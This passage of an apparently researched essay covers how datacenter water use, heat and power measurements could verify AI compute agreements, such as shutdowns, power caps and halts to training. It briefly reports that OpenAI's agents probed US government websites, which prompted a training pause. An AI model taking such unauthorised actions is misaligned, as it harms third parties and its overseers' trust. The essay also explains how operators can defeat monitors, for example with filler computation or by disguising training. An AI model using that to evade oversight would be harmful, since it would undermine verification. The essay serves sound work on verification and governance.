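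If all that water evaporated, it removed an average of about 40 MW of heat over the month. Allowing for blowdown lowers the estimate to between 20 and 31 MW. But Microsoft said it used water only when the outdoor temperature was above 29.3 °C. In cooler hours, outside air removed all the heat, so estimates based on the water bill leave out that heat. The computers' average load was therefore probably well above 40 MW.

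A second estimate supports this. Microsoft (2023) reports that its Iowa sites used 0.19 liters of water per kilowatt-hour in 2022. The industry calls this ratio water usage effectiveness and normally calculates it from the energy used by IT equipment. July's share of the year's water is unknown, but if it was between a quarter and a half, the sites used 87 to 174 million liters that year. At that rate, their average IT load was roughly 50 to 105 MW.

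Microsoft now publishes electricity and water use for each metropolitan area, so its later data allow a direct test of the conversion from water to heat. The last column of the table gives the estimate an analyst would get by assuming that every liter evaporated and that evaporation removed all the heat.

| Location, year to June 2025 | Average electricity use (MW) | Water withdrawn (thousand m³) | Liters per kWh | Power implied by the water (MW) |
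|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 39 | 423 | 1.25 | 32 |
| Phoenix | 109 | 981 | 1.03 | 75 |
| Des Moines | 246 | 264 | 0.12 | 20 |
| Gävle–Sandviken, Sweden | 80 | 14 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Jakarta | 2.5 | 84 | 3.8 | 6 |

The method's estimate is close in Singapore, which is hot all year, but too low by a factor of twelve in Des Moines and about eighty in Sweden. In Jakarta the estimate is too high because the site withdrew more than twice as much water as the heat from its electricity could have evaporated. The site must have drained much of that water or used it for something other than cooling.

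Most of the water figures in this table come from utility bills. Where Microsoft has no bill, it estimates water use from electricity use and the type of cooling, which would make the comparison circular. Microsoft's auditor did not review this part of the fact sheet.

The full formula does better for Des Moines. According to Microsoft's fact sheets, its Iowa sites need water for less than 10% of the year (2023) or less than 15% (2025). With a load of 246 MW, an f of 0.5 and water running for 10% of the year, the formula gives 200,000 to 320,000 cubic meters, depending on C. The real figure was 264,000. Some of this agreement is luck, since f is a guess, but it shows the formula can work when an outsider knows the cooling system and the climate.

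### Did training GPT-4 cause it?

The monthly figure is weak evidence that training accounted for all the water. O'Brien and Fingerhut did not claim that it did, but the timing could easily give readers that impression.

Water use depends strongly on the weather when a cooling system uses water only above a set temperature. If one July in Iowa has 200 hours above a 29.3 °C threshold and the next has 300, water use rises by about half even if computing doesn't change.

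The figure also covers several sites. Microsoft's fourth and fifth datacenters in the city were due to open in 2023, so three were probably running in July 2022, and these also served Microsoft's ordinary cloud customers. In 2020 Microsoft said its supercomputer for OpenAI had 10,000 graphics processors. At a generous 1 kW per processor, including the rest of the servers, the machine would have drawn 10 MW, or between a tenth and a fifth of the load estimated above. The machine that trained GPT-4 may have been much larger, but the water figure is not enough to determine its size.

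Nobody found Microsoft's Iowa supercomputer by looking at water records. Microsoft declined to tell the Associated Press in 2020 where it was, and its president, Brad Smith, named Iowa in May 2023, before the story about its water use came out that September. The utility had already noticed heavy summer use, which concerned it regardless of what the computers were doing. According to a 2022 document, the utility and the city would consider further Microsoft projects only if the company could significantly reduce its peak demand.

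The obvious check is to compare July 2022 with the surrounding months and other Julys, but O'Brien and Fingerhut don't give those figures, and later reports mostly give annual totals. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *An Iowa City With Five Microsoft Data Center Complexes* (2025), Microsoft used 68.5 million gallons in West Des Moines in 2024, or 2.62% of the utility's total. Business Record's *Energy, water use under close watch as data centers expand in Iowa* gives 48.8 million gallons for the first nine months of 2025.

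These totals suggest that summer use grew after the GPT-4 run. Axios' *Data centers are not to blame for central Iowa water crisis* (2025) repeats the July 2022 figure, saying that the five sites use "up to" 11.5 million gallons a month. But at that rate it would take six months to use 68.5 million gallons, and the cooling system needs water for less than 15% of the year. The busiest month of 2024 was therefore probably well above 11.5 million. This shows that Microsoft could use as much water as it did in July 2022 without the GPT-4 run. It does not rule out a contribution from that run, because Microsoft had more buildings by 2024 and may have been training other models in them.

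The 34% in the story's headline was the rise in Microsoft's worldwide water consumption from 2021 to 2022. Shaolei Ren, a researcher at the University of California, Riverside, attributed most of the growth to AI. Microsoft has since revised the rise to 11%, partly because it found water volumes it had not reported before. Microsoft's fiscal year 2022 ended on June 30, so it does not include July 2022.

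### What an analyst would need

Daily meter readings would help most in detecting changes in a datacenter's load. An analyst could compare days with the same temperature and humidity, and a lasting change in water use between such days would suggest a change in load. Monthly totals make this harder to see, because one hot week can affect water use more than a large change in computing.

The type of cooling determines whether estimating a datacenter's heat from its water use is worthwhile. Sites with wet cooling towers evaporate water all year, so their water use follows their heat much more closely than that of other sites. News 5 Cleveland's *How much water do data centers really use?* cites records showing that Google's datacenter in New Albany, Ohio, used more than 1 billion gallons in 2025. If towers there remove all the heat by evaporation, the average heat load was up to about 290 MW,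 or 215 MW if a quarter of the water became blowdown. An outsider could narrow this range with the actual blowdown share, which the site's wastewater records might supply.

The analyst also has to know where all the water comes from. In Quincy, Washington, 74% of Microsoft's water is recycled or otherwise not drinkable, and in Singapore 99% is, so an analyst who asked only the drinking-water utility would miss most of it. A site might also pump from its own wells or collect rain.

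A datacenter's share of a city's water use is a poor substitute for the volume it uses, because the share also depends on how much everyone else uses. Business Record reports that Microsoft accounts for 2 to 7% of the water the West Des Moines utility pumps in a month, while lawn watering and irrigation account for about 40% at peak times. The utility banned lawn watering in 2025, and Axios' *The three largest water users in West Des Moines* (2026) reports that the ban skewed that year's figures. A datacenter's share could rise during such a ban even if its own use stayed the same.

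### Large loads with little water

Water use is becoming a less reliable indicator of heat output at newer AI sites. A closed-loop system with dry outdoor units evaporates no water, so f is zero and the formula gives zero water use at any load.

Priest and Solomon (2026) write in *Inside Microsoft's two-decade push to cut water intensity while scaling for growth* that Microsoft introduced such a design for AI in 2024. They are Microsoft executives and their article is partly publicity, but the fact sheet's figures fit their general account. The company's average water use fell from 2.3 liters per kilowatt-hour in the early 2000s to 0.27 in 2025, mostly because it switched to cooling with outside air, long before it adopted closed loops. Its sites use water for cooling about 10% of the year in Virginia, up to 40% in Phoenix, and never in parts of Northern Europe.

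Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, is the clearest example of the new design. It came online in early spring 2026, according to the sustainability news site Trellis. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that most of the campus uses the closed loop and that the site may need up to 8.4 million gallons of water a year, with a peak of 350,000 gallons a day in the hottest weather. Evaporating all 8.4 million gallons would remove an average of 2.4 MW of heat. Epoch AI projects 2,263 MW of IT power when the campus is complete, so evaporation would remove only about 0.1% of the heat. Both numbers are forecasts and may not cover exactly the same buildings, but even a tenfold error would leave water use almost useless for estimating load. The campus's water use would mainly depend on the weather.

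Techstrong.it reports that Microsoft's next two buildings in West Des Moines will use what the company calls zero-water cooling. Annual water use in the city could then level off while computing grows, and a researcher who still inferred computing growth from water use would wrongly conclude that Microsoft had stopped expanding.

Southern Nevada's water authority voted in 2021 to stop allowing evaporative cooling in new buildings. KTNV's *Water required* uses 2025 records to compare two datacenters there. Google's older datacenter in Henderson used 404 million gallons, while Novva's closed-loop site used 551,000 gallons, about 1/700 as much. The article does not give either site's power, so part of the gap may come from a difference in size.

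Datacenters still use evaporative cooling because it saves electricity. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a paper about datacenters and public water systems, cites an estimate that evaporative cooling lowers the electricity demand of a large company's new campuses in Louisiana by 25 to 35% compared with dry cooling, at the time of year when the grid is most strained. WSLS's *Google data center water estimates go public* (2026) reports an agreement for 2 to 8 million gallons a day for a campus Google plans in Botetourt County, Virginia. If three quarters of that water evaporated, it would remove roughly 160 to 630 MW of heat. The agreement gives an early idea of the campus's planned capacity, but not of how much of that capacity Google will use.

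### Who holds the records

Most American datacenters buy water from a public utility, which has the best data because it reads the meter. Outsiders' access to that data varies from place to place. Columbus, Ohio, released its figures after a public records request, and West Des Moines Water Works has answered reporters' questions for years. Elsewhere, according to News 5 Cleveland, confidentiality agreements and state laws let companies keep their water use private. GIJN, an international network of investigative reporters, describes cases in which bodies refused to share data with journalists. Microsoft asked for its water figures at Mount Pleasant to be treated as trade secrets, then withdrew the request. When the Botetourt agreement was first made public, it was redacted.

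Permits and contracts are often easier to find than records of actual water use, but they only set limits. West Des Moines allows Microsoft up to 5 million gallons a day, about 27 times the company's average use in 2024. Iowa requires a state permit for anyone using more than 25,000 gallons a day, but Microsoft buys from the city utility, so its water presumably falls under the utility's permit.

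Company reports cover more places in less detail. Microsoft's fact sheet gives one annual total for each metropolitan area, so it doesn't show seasonal changes or the water use of individual buildings. It includes only datacenters that Microsoft owns, so it would leave out the Amsterdam site, which Microsoft will lease from the developer Pure DC. Jonathan Koomey, who has studied datacenters since the 1990s, told Flatwater Free Press (*Data centers can guzzle serious water*) that Meta, Google and Amazon are relatively open about their water use and that xAI is less so.

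New laws may fill some of these gaps. *Estimating data center water use* (2026), a review of research methods, counts more than 120 local, state and federal policies that American lawmakers have introduced on the subject since January 2025. For Love of Water (2026), an environmental group, describes a proposed federal act that would require the Environmental Protection Agency to collect data quarterly. Quarterly data would show differences between summer and winter but not most changes in load.

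Minnesota lawmakers have proposed extra scrutiny for projects that use more than 100 million gallons of water a year. Microsoft's West Des Moines datacenters, which averaged almost 250 MW, would fall below that threshold, as would the forecast water use at Mount Pleasant. A threshold based on water would miss the sites with the most efficient cooling, including some of the largest AI campuses.

### Why reactors need no water bill

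Analysts studying North Korea cannot get water records from a utility, but satellites can photograph the outlet where the older reactor at Yongbyon discharges its warm cooling water. At full power the reactor gives off only 25 MW of heat, but it takes in about 52,000 cubic meters of river water a day if the water warms by 10 °C, and it returns all of it. That daily intake is more than Microsoft's West Des Moines datacenters took in during all of July 2022.

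Evaporative datacenters leave much less to photograph than the Yongbyon reactor does. Part of their water evaporates, often without a visible plume, and the rest goes down a sewer. But their water meters measure volume, which images of the Yongbyon outlet have never shown. If an analyst had that volume for Yongbyon, along with the water temperature at the intake and outlet, they could calculate the reactor's power directly. North Korea has both kinds of reading, but nobody outside the country has been able to check them since it expelled inspectors in 2009.

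## Whether heat can distinguish training from inference

A reactor's heat gives a rough measure of the plutonium in its fuel, but a datacenter's heat does not show whether its chips trained a model or ran inference. The chips turn each watt of electricity into a watt of heat whatever they calculate.

Heat doesn't determine the amount of calculation either. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, cite estimates for an older generation of chips in which an arithmetic operation or on-chip memory access used between 0.03 and 100 picojoules, depending on the number format and where the data was stored. Whole programs mix low-energy and high-energy operations, so their average energy per operation varies much less. But computing has no fixed ratio of operations to heat comparable to a reactor's grams of plutonium per MWt-day.

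### What a reactor's timetable gives away

Timing is another possible clue to purpose. The neutrons that create plutonium-239 in reactor fuel also turn some of it into plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and makes a bomb harder to design, so an operator who wants weapons-grade plutonium takes the fuel out early. This is why Zhang is suspicious of power reactors that stop often.

Based on Park and Glaser's fuel lifetimes, North Korea's light-water reactor would need refueling once in four years at full power if it made only electricity, and seven times if it made both tritium and weapons-grade plutonium.

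Counting shutdowns is not enough to establish a reactor's purpose, because reactors also stop for repairs. Yongbyon's older reactor stopped eleven times in the year to August 2024, each time too briefly to unload its core. Beyond Parallel warns that thermal images cannot distinguish a reactor under maintenance from one making plutonium for weapons. Shutdowns also don't indicate the purpose of reactors that change fuel while running, as many heavy-water power stations do. For reactors that must stop to refuel, a long record of when they stopped and for how long does provide evidence of their purpose.

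Training and inference also have different timetables, but the clearest differences last seconds instead of months.

### Why training makes power swing

A large training run divides each step among thousands of chips, which each process a share of the data and then exchange results before any of them starts the next step. The chips draw close to full power while calculating and much less while waiting for each other. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for AI racks, describes an Nvidia H100 chip's power falling by about 80% within milliseconds at such a pause.

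Swings in power draw add up when many chips are synchronized. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts an H100's draw at 700 watts when working and about 100 when idle. Power-supply losses bring the difference to 667 watts at the grid connection, so 100,000 chips in step would swing by 66.7 MW. If the same chips rose and fell independently, their swings would mostly cancel, and the total would typically vary by a few hundred kilowatts. The paper reports that measured swings in training repeat from once a second to once every tens of seconds.

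Meta reported sudden power fluctuations of tens of megawatts across the datacenter while training its Llama 3.1 405B language model, as quoted in Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026) puts the largest swings at hundreds of megawatts.

Inference has no comparable need to keep a whole site in step, because different groups of servers can answer different users without exchanging data. Power still varies within a server, because reading a prompt (prefill) takes more power than generating the answer (decode). *From Servers to Sites* (2026) models each server as moving rapidly between prefill, decode and idle, and adds up the power of many servers to simulate a site. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting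 AI Workloads* (2026) predicts smaller fluctuations from inference because fewer servers work in step.

A study cited in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* found the same difference in cloud datacenters. Even at the peak, about 3% of a cluster's power budget stayed unused in training, where power peaks coincide, and about 21% in inference, where they mostly don't.

The swings in power demand are a problem for power companies. According to NVIDIA, power stations need between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, and repeated swings can damage equipment. Engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA address the problem in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025). NVIDIA has since added controls to its GB200 chips that limit how fast power can rise and keep it from falling too far.

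Operators can also smooth the load in software. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a 150 MW cluster with about 83,000 GB200 chips, where engineers fill the pauses in training with meaningless calculations. The filler can draw almost 800 watts per chip, and it drops when real work needs the hardware. It eliminated the training pulses and reduced performance by less than 3%. With this filler, the site gives off more heat than its useful computing alone would produce, and a flat power curve is no longer evidence of inference.

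### What gets through the cooling system

Even without smoothing, the swings would hardly reach the outdoor cooling equipment. Suppose 1,000 cubic meters of water circulate through a system that removes 100 MW. A short change in power changes the water's temperature by

temperature change = ΔP × t ÷ (M × c)

where ΔP is the change in power, t how long it lasts, M the mass of the water (1 million kg) and c its specific heat (4,200 joules per kilogram per degree). A swing of 30 MW lasting one second changes the temperature by about 0.007 °C. An ordinary thermal camera on a drone can detect about 0.05 °C, so it would miss this even if it could look straight at the water.

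For longer changes, the cooling system has time to remove some of the extra heat. If the water warms by 10 °C as it passes the computers, 2.4 cubic meters flow past every second and a full circuit takes 420 seconds, or seven minutes. Treating the water as well mixed gives the share of a regular swing that reaches the outdoor equipment:

share = 1 ÷ √(1 + (2π × 420 ÷ T)²)

T is the length of one cycle in seconds.

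| Length of one cycle | Share that gets through | What a 30 MW swing becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.04% | 0.01 MW |
| 10 seconds | 0.4% | 0.1 MW |
| 1 minute | 2% | 0.7 MW |
| 10 minutes | 22% | 7 MW |
| 1 hour | 81% | 24 MW |
| 1 day | almost 100% | 30 MW |

A system with a tenth as much water would still pass only 0.4% of a one-second swing. The temperature of the water leaving a single rack could vary more than this model suggests. But pipes of different lengths blend the flows from thousands of racks, and the metal in heat exchangers and chillers damps the variation further.

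Longer interruptions are easier to detect. Training runs pause to save copies of the model, called checkpoints. If saving one cut a site's power by 80 MW for a minute, the water would cool by about 1 °C and then recover. A thermometer on the pipe would register that, though the fans might barely change speed. A fault that stopped the run for an hour would reduce the heat released outdoors by tens of megawatts.

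Sudden stops in training could be the computing equivalent of a reactor's refueling shutdown. Every chip in a training run waits for the slowest one, so a single failure can halt the whole run, whereas inference servers can usually fail one at a time without stopping the others. A site that repeatedly lost most of its heat output at once over several months, and recovered within hours each time, would look more like a training site. If two campuses did so in the same hour, they might be sharing one run.

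Satellites would miss nearly all one-hour stops in training. Landsat passes are eight days apart, so the chance that one falls within a particular one-hour stop is about one in 200, and clouds lower it further. A fixed thermal camera or a microphone near the fans could record every stop of that length, but the equipment would need a legal location for months, and its owner would still have to rule out other causes. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* reports that winter weather disrupted the liquid cooling at Stargate Abilene and took several buildings offline for days, which from outside would look much like a halted training run.

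### Daily cycles and their confounders

People type fewer questions at night, so a site that mainly runs inference for one region should use less power then, while a training run's power use stays the same. This difference lasts for hours, long enough to show up in the heat that the cooling system releases.

The weather also produces a daily cycle, however. A site that blows out air at 45 °C under a constant 100 MW load moves about 8,300 cubic meters a second on a 35 °C afternoon and 3,300 on a 20 °C night. If its load falls to 60 MW overnight, the flow drops to 2,000. The fans slow down a great deal at night in both cases, so an observer would also need the temperature of the outgoing air to tell them apart.

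Inference doesn't always follow people's waking hours. Operators can fill the quiet hours with bulk work, such as processing documents or testing models on thousands of questions. A service with users on several continents may have little nightly drop in demand.

Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference. A model produces many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Producing the answers is inference, and it can take most of the computing. The datacenter's power curve may then resemble that of one serving a busy chatbot, but without the dip that occurs when users sleep.

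Many sites also do both training and inference. According to Tom's Hardware, two buildings at Abilene were already doing both in March 2026. Epoch AI notes that AI companies' deals to rent computing are often secret, so even a complete analysis of a building may not show who uses it or how much of it they use.

Steady heat is therefore weak evidence of training. If 90% of training sites and 50% of inference sites have a flat load, seeing one would raise an observer's probability of training from 50% to only 64%. Both shares are guesses, but a flat load would be strong evidence only if it were rare among inference sites, which is unlikely because bulk inference work can also keep the load flat.

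### Classifying work from electrical signals

Researchers have done much better with electrical measurements taken close to the chips. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine types of chip and trained a classifier to separate training from everything else. It was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly labeled about 3% of the other work as training.

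The chip's owner controls the software that reports those readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided relying on that software by clamping a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples, covering seventeen language models and twenty-five kinds of non-AI work, at 10 million readings a second. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. Training was most recognizable when the chip updated the model's parameters, because memory speed limits that step and the chip draws less power.

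The method cannot work on heat. Its probe does not respond to changes slower than 34 cycles a second, and its classifier uses features that do not depend on the overall strength of the signal. A cooling system removes the fast changes that the method relies on and passes on the average power, which the classifier does not use.

A meter on a site's main supply needs less access than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this idea on simulated power curves. Training in their model repeats between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second and falls by about 30% in each pause. Real runs speed up and slow down a little, so the researchers used a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers use to follow a drifting tone. It divides a five-minute recording into 16-second frames, measures how far each frequency stands out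 in each frame, and looks for the best continuous path:

score = (sum of prominence along the path − penalty for jumps in frequency) ÷ number of frames

A training run appears as a long, bright path, while inference appears as scattered noise. When the operator did not try to hide training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

With a 1% false-alarm rate, judging each of a day's 288 five-minute recordings separately would produce about three false alarms a day. The researchers therefore gave each recording a factor of 1 ÷ (2√p), where p is the fraction of recordings without a large training run that would score at least as high, and multiplied the factors together. The alarm sounds when the running product exceeds 1,000. A recording with p = 0.01 has a factor of 5, so five in a row are enough. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run,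 the combined test raised three false alarms.

Detection stayed high only if the meter took at least two readings a second and averaged each over half a second or less. With one-second averages, it fell to about a third. A one-second average of a pattern that repeats every second covers exactly one full cycle, so every reading is the same. The 150 MW cluster's own rack meters average over one second and log a value every few seconds, so their records would not meet this requirement. The water in the example above takes seven minutes to circulate, 840 times the half-second limit.

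The evidence also has a large gap, as the researchers acknowledge, because they had no recordings from a real datacenter with thousands of chips and did not check their own inference model against measurements. Some inference may have a training-like rhythm, for example when many servers process prompts in bulk. Measuring a single A100 chip would not settle this, because the training rhythm changed its power draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts. The deep swings in power come from many chips waiting for each other.

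Grid operators could also supply measurements. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) proposes using control data that operators already collect from substations. According to the paper, one training job spread over several campuses would give them all the same load rhythm. Such systems typically take a reading every few seconds, which is too slow for a one-second cycle but could be enough for slower ones. Open datasets such as *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), which contains power measurements for fine-tuning and inference, may help researchers test these methods on hardware they don't own.

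In their study of covert computing, Kimpson and colleagues list a thermal camera beside the rack among the sensors an inspector might use, but they measured only power. A camera that close would record temperature changes in the metal before the cooling water blurred them together. It might detect pauses of several seconds, though probably not the parameter updates that Gargiulo and Kulp relied on.

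### Meters installed with the operator's consent

If an operator agrees to a meter, an inspector can also record the operator's permitted work and watch for departures from that baseline. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. A model that learned only from idle time and inference flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training. It also caught all 188 bursts of training during a day of inference, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

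The method depends on a good baseline. In one test, Kimpson left idle time and prompt processing out of the recordings used to fit the model, but included idle time in those used to set the alarm threshold. Idle time differed so much from the first set of recordings that it raised the threshold. The monitor then missed all 188 bursts, but it also raised no false alarms, so the failure wasn't obvious. An inspector can detect this kind of failure by running known training on the chip. The working monitor flagged all of that training, while the faulty one flagged 0.17%.

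Monitoring a whole site with chip-level probes would be a large undertaking. A 100 MW site has some 48,000 modern chips. If each produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 5,500 an hour. They would have to look for simultaneous alarms from many chips, which a real training run should cause. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would also need a continuous presence on site.

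| Study | Measurement | Access needed | Result | Would it work on heat alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings from the chip, once a second | The chip's software, protected against tampering | 98.2% accuracy | Unlikely, since most of the readings have no thermal counterpart |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current, 10 million times a second | Probe on the chip's power cables | 97% accuracy | No, since it uses only fast changes |
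| Kimpson | Current, 200,000 times a second | The same, plus a baseline of permitted work | At least 99.9% of training samples flagged | No, for the same reason |
| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated datacenter | Site power, 20 times a second | Meter on the supply | At least 96% of runs detected | No, since it needs half-second averages or shorter |

Operators can make all of these methods less reliable by disguising training, though this usually makes it slower or less efficient. Equipment installed to smooth the load for the grid can have the same effect, even if the operator isn't trying to hide anything. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing the meter between the smoothing equipment and the chips, or on the equipment itself, since a battery that flattens the load must charge and discharge in time with the training. This would not help where the chips run meaningless calculations during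 pauses in training.

### Checking a shutdown, a cap or a halt to training

Heat would be most useful for checking a full shutdown. An idle datacenter still gives off perhaps a quarter of its maximum heat, and one without power soon gives off none, so cold chillers and transformers across the whole site would be good evidence that the owner had switched it off. A small part left running would be harder to detect. If xAI's Colossus 2 kept only 5% of its capacity running, most outside sensors might miss it, even though that capacity would equal about 55,000 H100 chips by Epoch AI's estimate.

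The satellite visits every few days that Zhang and von Hippel considered adequate for reactors would be too rare for the largest AI sites. A rough measure is the 10²⁶ operations above which a former American rule required developers to report a training run:

time = 10²⁶ ÷ (number of H100-equivalents × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × efficiency)

The middle figure is Epoch AI's value for the peak speed of an H100, in operations per second. If training runs at 40% of that speed, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents needs about 15 days. Colossus 2, with roughly 1.1 million, needs about 31 hours, so the whole run could fit between two satellite passes.

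An ordinary electricity meter, which the utility normally already has, is the natural tool for checking compliance with a cap on power. Estimates based on heat observed from outside the site are much too coarse. Even Epoch AI's estimates of capacity, which is easier to estimate than load, can be off by a factor of 1.4, so a site using 130 MW under a 100 MW cap could easily appear compliant.

Limiting power only loosely limits computing. At the 150 MW cluster, lowering each chip's power limit from 1,200 to 900 watts reduced its power use by 25% but its performance by only 12%. The same paper estimates that GB200 chips do 1.9 times as much work as H100s within the same 150 MW.

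Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much undeclared work a perfect power meter could leave unnoticed. Their energy limit is, in simplified form,

hidden work = h × (r₁ − r₂) ÷ r₃

as a fraction of the machine's capacity. Here h is the fraction that the declared work uses, r₁ and r₂ are the most and least energy that each declared operation could plausibly need, and r₃ is the least that an undeclared operation could need. Uncertainty about idle power and cooling adds a smaller term, and the spare time on the machine sets a second limit. Measurements on A100 chips gave a worst case of 1.16, meaning that the meter could not rule out more hidden work than the machine's full declared capacity. In a schedule that matched the declared energy use, they found room for at least 0.41. If inspectors could also rerun the declared work under the same conditions, and accepted further restrictions on the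 operator, the figure fell to 0.059.

Some proposals would restrict only training, and a halt to training alone is the hardest promise to check from outside. Rahman and Tajdari describe a 2025 plan by Scher and colleagues to monitor and restrict training above certain sizes while allowing inference. A company could comply by moving all its chips from training to inference, and the site would give off as much heat as before.

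| Promise | Satellite images of heat | Cameras or microphones outside the fence | Meters installed with consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | Good for stops of weeks, with gaps between passes | Good within hours | Nearly conclusive if they cover every supply |
| Cap on power | Only large violations | Rough, and only after calibration | Direct for power, loose for computing |
| Halt to training | No | At most a hint from daily cycles or sudden stops | Promising for synchronized training, but untested on a full site |

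### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's recent pauses are examples of the third kind of promise. *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the first in August. According to Axios, for two weeks OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning aimed at deploying its latest models. In September, the Associated Press reported a broader pause after OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said this pause covered other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as inference in which those models used tools.

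Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have published a reading of power or heat from either pause. Such a reading would have been hard to interpret. If the paused runs had used a fifth of the roughly 1.2 GW planned for Abilene, and OpenAI had left those chips idle at a quarter of their power, the campus would have given off about 180 MW less heat, a drop of 15%. That is seven times the full output of Yongbyon's older reactor, but a change in the weather could affect the cooling fans more than that drop would. If OpenAI had given the chips other work, the heat might not have changed.

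The August pause applied to a type of training that consists largely of inference, so even a fast meter on the supply might not have detected it. The September pause would have been even harder to check, because it applied to some models and not others. Classifiers trained to separate training from inference cannot show whether a chip is running a company's newest model or an older one. Checking that would take job records that the operator could not alter, or a baseline for each permitted model, recorded on the same chips before the pause.
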